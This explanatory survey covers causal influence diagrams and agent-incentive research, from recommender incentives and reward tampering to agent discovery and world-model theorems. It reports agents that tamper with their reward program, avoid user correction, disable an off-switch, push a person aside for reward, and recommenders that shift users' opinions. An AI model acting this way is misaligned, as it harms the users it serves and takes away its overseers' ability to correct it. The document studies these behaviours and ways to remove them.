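The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses which posts to show a user. The user's original opinions influence both the system's model of those opinions and the opinions the user holds later. The system observes its model and picks the posts. The posts influence the later opinions, and posts and later opinions together determine the clicks, which are the system's utility. Applying the four criteria gives:

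| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last entry is the worrying one because it comes from the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. In a hypothetical example of this problem, post A doesn't change the user's opinions and earns 0.5 clicks on average, whatever the user thinks. Post B changes the user's opinions with probability 0.4, and earns 0.9 clicks on average if they change and 0.4 if they don't.

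| Scoring rule | Post A | Post B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6 | B |
| Predicted clicks at the original opinions | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |

Under the first rule the system shows B. We can check the definition by keeping B on the screen but giving the user the opinions they would have had after seeing A. Expected clicks then fall from 0.6 to 0.4, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions, and influencing them adds 0.2 expected clicks.

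The second rule, a redesign proposed by Everitt and colleagues, replaces actual clicks with those that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the utility, and with it the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The direct path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the system still has an incentive to show posts the user likes. The prediction must exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user, for example by training the model on posts offered individually.

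Whether the incentive exists also depends on the probabilities, not just the graph. If B shifted opinions with probability 0.1, it would earn only 0.45 clicks, so the system would choose A and have no instrumental control incentive on opinions, although the graph would be the same. A system without the incentive can still change opinions. Suppose a post C would earn 0.55 clicks at the user's original opinions and also happens to shift them. The redesigned system would prefer C to A, and the shift would be a side effect, which the definition deliberately excludes.

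This analysis depends on the designer drawing the right graph. Someone who did not realise that posts affect opinions would leave out that arrow and find nothing wrong. Everitt and colleagues reply that many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the system and its objective. That is a fair answer for the arrow from clicks to reward, but not for the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a claim about people. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues began work on identifying agents and their graphs by experiment.

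### Unfairness as a response incentive

Response incentives can be desirable, for instance on a shutdown button, but they are a warning sign on race or gender. In the fairness example from *Agent Incentives*, a university trains a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which high school applicants attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grades, while gender affects none of these.

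Gender is not requisite, so the minimal reduction removes its information link. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that some applicants would have received a different prediction had their race been different. Hiding race from the system does not remove the unfairness, which comes through the high school. Hiding the high school removes the response incentive, but race then has value of information, so the system would use race if some other input revealed it.

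### Removing paths to prevent tampering

The 2019 paper had already used diagrams to analyse how a question-answering system could make its own predictions come true. If investors trust a system that is rewarded for correct answers, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt may cause the bankruptcy and so earn the reward. In the diagram, this path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had proposed flipping a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the system gets no reward, which cuts the arrows into the reward. On tails, the system is rewarded for accuracy but nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world. The system therefore never has both a reason and a means to influence events.

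In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues applied the method to agents that interfere with their own source of reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward that a program computes, and the agent may be able to alter that program. Their example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. Its behaviour depends on how it evaluates the future.

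| What the agent maximises | Best behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Reward from whatever program is in place at each later step | Changes the program to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Reward by the present program, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Reward by the present program, planning as if later changes will not affect its actions | Neither tampers nor avoids correction, and collects diamonds |
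| Reward by the user's intended program, which it has to infer | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

In the first design, a path runs from the agent's action through the later program to the reward. The second design removes that path by scoring the future with the present program, but it still has a path from the action through the later program to the agent's own later actions. The agent can therefore preserve a mistaken program to make sure it keeps collecting rocks. The third design removes this path too. In the fourth, the agent may still have an incentive to influence the data it gets from the user, but only to make them more informative, which could be harmless or could mean interrogating the user by force.

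These results hold only if certain arrows are absent from the diagram, and a designer has to justify leaving them out. For example, the reward program is assumed to affect the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other agents can inspect the program, because the agent might then alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the program from tampering with its inputs, as when an agent tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera. They suggest basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on raw observations, which works only if the program can interpret those beliefs correctly.

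Different training methods can also correspond to different graphs. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes a study by Eric Langlois and Everitt of how learning algorithms respond when a user interrupts them. Methods that search over whole policies take every causal effect into account, so they learn to disable an off-switch and obscure their policy. Q-learning, a common method whose update rule assumes that the agent can take the best next action, does neither. Langlois and Everitt confirmed these predictions in small simulated environments.

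### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the structure shared by the frozen prediction of clicks and several of the tampering remedies into a general method. The designer marks part of the environment, such as a user's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The agent then maximises only those effects on reward that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate these, the designer picks a default action, works out how the delicate part would have developed under it, and scores every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way. The calculation adapts Pearl's 2001 definition of path-specific effects.

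Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score each action as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

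In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore also requires what they call stability, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Users' tastes in this simulation are not stable, so removing the incentive to influence them is not enough to protect them. Farquhar and colleagues consider proving stability an open problem and note that earlier proposals had relied on it without acknowledging it.

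Beyond a single time step, these path-specific effects are also not identifiable, even from experiments, without further assumptions. A designer can calculate them in a simulator, where all the equations are available, but must approximate them elsewhere. Choosing what counts as delicate is an ethical decision that the mathematics does not settle.

### More than one decision

The 2021 criteria cover a single decision, but most agents make many. They can be applied to such agents by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or by fixing the policy for all later decisions and analysing the next one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals directly with several decisions in soluble diagrams, where the best rule for each decision can be found without knowing which rules the agent followed at earlier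 ones. A diagram is always soluble if the agent remembers its past decisions and observations.

Their criterion removes nonrequisite information links one at a time, rechecking the rest after each removal because deleting one link can make another useless. A chance variable X can have value of information for a decision D if and only if the link from X to D remains at the end. Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson had shown around 2000 that the removed links are worthless. The new result is that every remaining link from a chance variable can be valuable.

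The proof is harder than for one decision because a later decision can make an earlier one's information redundant. Suppose the agent earns 1 if its final output matches a random bit X. If it can find out X at the later decision, it gains nothing from observing X at the earlier one. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore construct a case in which the agent's earlier decision determines which of several random bits it sees at the later one. It must then report that bit's position and value, and the position reveals whether the earlier decision matched X. The agent can get full utility only if it observes X at the earlier decision.

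The criterion confirms, for example, that an AI system taking repeated suggestions from a human can gain by observing each one, because the suggestions carry information about the reward. For settings with several decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues left response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives to future work. Carey later showed that information can be valuable in many graphs where the strongest existing criterion could not rule this out, but in 2024 there was still no complete criterion for value of information in all graphs.

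## From causal models drawn by researchers to causal models learned by agents (2022–2026)

The incentive criteria in *Agent Incentives* are only as reliable as the diagram they are applied to, which someone has to draw and label first. Starting in 2022, researchers at DeepMind studied how to derive such diagrams from experiments, and then whether a capable agent must have learned a causal model of its environment.

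### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

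To make its definition of an agent testable, "Discovering Agents" gives every variable in a structural causal model a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese. The 0.75 is part of X's mechanism, and the 0.9 is part of U's.

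| | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse lands where it chose with probability 0.25 | 30% | 70% |

An experimenter who does not know which variable is the decision can find out as follows.

1. Hold all the variables and mechanisms fixed except two, vary one of the two, and see whether the other changes. Repeating this for every pair recovers the arrows D → X → U. It also recovers arrows into the mouse's decision rule from the mechanisms of X and U, because the mouse changes direction when either probability changes.
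2. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse lands. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
3. Restore that link and make the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse now stops responding to changes in the cheese's location as well, so it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.
4. Label D a decision, U its utility and X an ordinary variable. The result is the causal influence diagram (CID).

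Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two are demanding: agents always choose optimally, and the experimenter can change any mechanism in a way the agent can take into account. The mouse, for instance, needs many trials on the new ice before the experimenter records its choice.

This definition has odd consequences for machines. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Similarly, a policy that engineers freeze after reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but the training process is. A language model that changes its plan after reading in its prompt that its actions now have different effects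 would seem to meet the definition without retraining.

The procedure merges agents that share a utility, such as a person and a robot assistant working towards the same goal. Its labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the true utility is missing from the model, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities instead.

### Mistakes in earlier diagrams

Kenton and colleagues used mechanism variables to identify a gap in the analysis of the recommender that maximises predicted clicks. Whether the system lacks an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers train the click predictor on past users whose opinions were shifted by earlier posts, then a change in how people react to posts changes the predictor, which in turn changes the system's policy. The system is then adapting to its own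 influence on people. The same diagram fits both this system and the safe one, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had raised a related objection in 2019. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates the reward of each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's objective is accuracy. A diagram with the critic as the only agent implies no incentive to influence the environment, although the combined system steers the environment towards reward. The experimental procedure finds two agents here, so the single-agent criteria do not apply. A coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent shows the incentive to influence the environment.

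Mechanism variables also proved useful in the older dispute over Newcomb's problem. A 2023 paper by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group, uses them to define different decision theories.

### Coping with a changed environment

Kenton and colleagues studied the experimenter's model of the agent, while Richens and Everitt (2024) studied the agent's model of the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can perform well across a large enough set of distributional shifts, meaning changes in the environment between training and use.

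In their set-up, an agent makes one decision to maximise a known utility. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable by a rule that ignores every other variable, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. Random mixtures of these interventions also count as shifts. The agent learns which shift has occurred and must choose a policy without retraining. Its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable, must never exceed δ.

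The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the probabilities in the environment, and that the decision not affect anything else that affects the utility, just as a classifier's label does not alter the image. For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the agent's policies under all the shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. The recovered model is exact when regret is zero, but when regret is small, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

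The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. In an invented example, an agent earns 1 for correctly betting whether a pavement is wet. An analyst who sees only the bets wants to find r, the probability that a running sprinkler wets the pavement. The analyst tells the agent that, with probability q, someone has switched the sprinkler on, and that otherwise someone has kept the pavement dry. The chance of a wet pavement is then qr, so the agent should bet on "wet" when qr exceeds one half. If its bets change at q = 0.625, then r = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

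A similar mixture with the sprinkler off might give a 0.3 chance of a wet pavement, which shows that the sprinkler affects the pavement. If the analyst leaves the sprinkler alone and finds a 0.45 chance, the sprinkler must run 30% of the time, because 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. The analyst has learned this from bets about the pavement alone. The general proof works backwards in the same way from the utility through all its causes.

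A classifier's training data may give the joint distribution of features and labels without showing which causes the other. An agent that copes with interventions on both must have learned the causal direction, which is a causal discovery problem that the training data alone may not settle.

The theorem requires robustness to shifts in every relevant variable, including ones the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expected that an agent robust to fewer shifts would need only part of the causal model, and that the result would extend to decisions that change the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan made this extension in 2025 for sequences of decisions.

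### Pursuing new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that face new goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other. A world model here means an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The agent's policy then determines an estimate whose error satisfies

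|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.08 for n = 101 and 0.025 for n = 1,001. So an agent that often fails must still have accurate information about its environment if its success rate stays within the bound on very long goals.

The proof again uses a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a robot will try a stiff door ten times and must first commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. If each attempt works with probability 0.7, the chance of more than six openings is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. Someone who sees only this switch can infer that each attempt works with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow that range. A suboptimal robot may switch too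 early or too late, which widens the range.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without a world model, since it can succeed by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing that action's probability of success.

They tested the recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on records of random behaviour that varied in length. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle. This is encouraging for using the method on imperfect agents, though the environment was tiny.

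An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to adapt to new environments. If two variables change in the same time step, the agent can use the transition probabilities to predict both without knowing which one influences the other. Those predictions are enough to plan for any goal, but the agent needs to know the direction of influence to cope with an intervention on one of the variables.

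### Criticisms and extensions in 2026

A general agent is unlikely to be equally competent at everything. An agent that uses websites may understand every step except logging in, and one such weakness can make a guarantee over all goals useless. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for agents that are not optimal and whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 100%, such an agent fails more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. The 2025 theorem still holds at any fixed depth n, but these agents cannot satisfy its condition at every depth, so increasing n indefinitely will not drive the guaranteed error to zero.

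Lu and colleagues instead assess one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends on that transition alone. For δ below one half, their bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, n = 20 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.04, compared with 0.17 under the 2025 bound. However, their certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of a known environment. Richens and colleagues hoped extracted world models would help with safety in environments that an agent's overseers do not understand, and the algorithm can't certify what the agent knows about those.

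Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random, and showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required low regret only on average over a set of tests. Nayebi finds that when part of the state is hidden, low average regret does not identify the underlying transition probabilities without further assumptions, but it does force the agent to have a memory that separates histories when the tests require different predictions for them.

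### Applying the theorems to a language model

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 theorem proves that a particular language model has a world model. Someone would first have to show that the model meets the relevant regret bound, either under interventions on every variable that matters (2024) or on a suitable family of long goals (2025). A high score on an ordinary benchmark is much weaker evidence.

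Even a model that met the bound might not use a world model to plan. The theorems show that an analyst could reconstruct one from the policy, but Richens and colleagues say this does not settle how the agent uses the information. Poor performance would not rule out a world model, because an agent can know its environment well and plan badly. Researchers also use the term "world model" in different ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that any policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a model.

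### Pearl's hierarchy and deep learning

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: which things occur together, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened in a particular case. He holds that data from one level alone cannot answer questions from a higher one. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues formalised this in 2022 as the causal hierarchy theorem. As Richens and Everitt summarise it, complete knowledge of the observational distribution is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. The back-door formula is consistent with the theorem because it relies on a causal graph as well as data.

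There is a similar gap between interventions and counterfactuals. Nayebi shows that an agent's behaviour can reveal exactly how likely each outcome is under each action without revealing what would have happened on a particular occasion had the agent acted differently. In the same way, a medical trial in which half the patients die with or without treatment does not show whether a treated patient who died would have survived without it.

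In 2018 Pearl described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting and argued that human-level AI was impossible without causal reasoning. The 2024 theorem supports his claim about causal reasoning, at least for agents that must cope with many kinds of change. But it applies however the agent was trained, so it gives no reason to think that neural networks can't acquire causal knowledge. The causal hierarchy theorem rules out acquiring such knowledge only for a system that learns from passive observation and has no other assumptions.

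Many AI systems learn from interventions or from reports of them. A reinforcement learning agent acts and observes the result, so its data come from interventions. A language model does not act while it is trained on text, but much of that text describes interventions, such as clinical trials, laboratory work and fixes to programs. For example, a sentence reporting that a drug lowered blood pressure in a randomised trial describes the effect of do(drug), even though the model only observes the sentence. Such reports give the model a source of causal knowledge that a table of patient records lacks. They do not help with interventions that nobody has tried or described, unless the model can infer their effects from what it knows about other interventions.

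In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models could do that. Richens and Everitt cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues in which models achieved the best results to date on tests of causal reasoning. They also cite a paper in which Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots", able to talk about causes without being causal. By 2026, AI agents routinely found faults in software by changing the code, running it and using the result to decide what to change next. This is experimentation, which "curve fitting" describes poorly. Pearl's verdict better fit the systems of its time that learned to label a fixed set of images.

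### Interventions inside the network

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, apply Pearl's interventions to activations, the numbers a network calculates on the way to its answer. In 2025, Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out a theory of this called causal abstraction. Under this theory, a simple causal model correctly describes a network at a high level if matching interventions on both have matching effects. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network adds three numbers by first storing the sum of the first two. The researcher runs it on 4 + 5 + 6, copies the activations thought to hold the 9, and inserts them while the network is processing 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 12. Being able to read the 9 from the activations would not by itself show that the network uses it. Richens and Everitt describe a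 related experiment on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions outside its training data. Such experiments can give evidence about how a particular network works, which the world-model theorems cannot, but researchers have to propose the high-level variables themselves. Richens and colleagues also warn of circularity, since requiring an agent to behave well under these interventions comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model.
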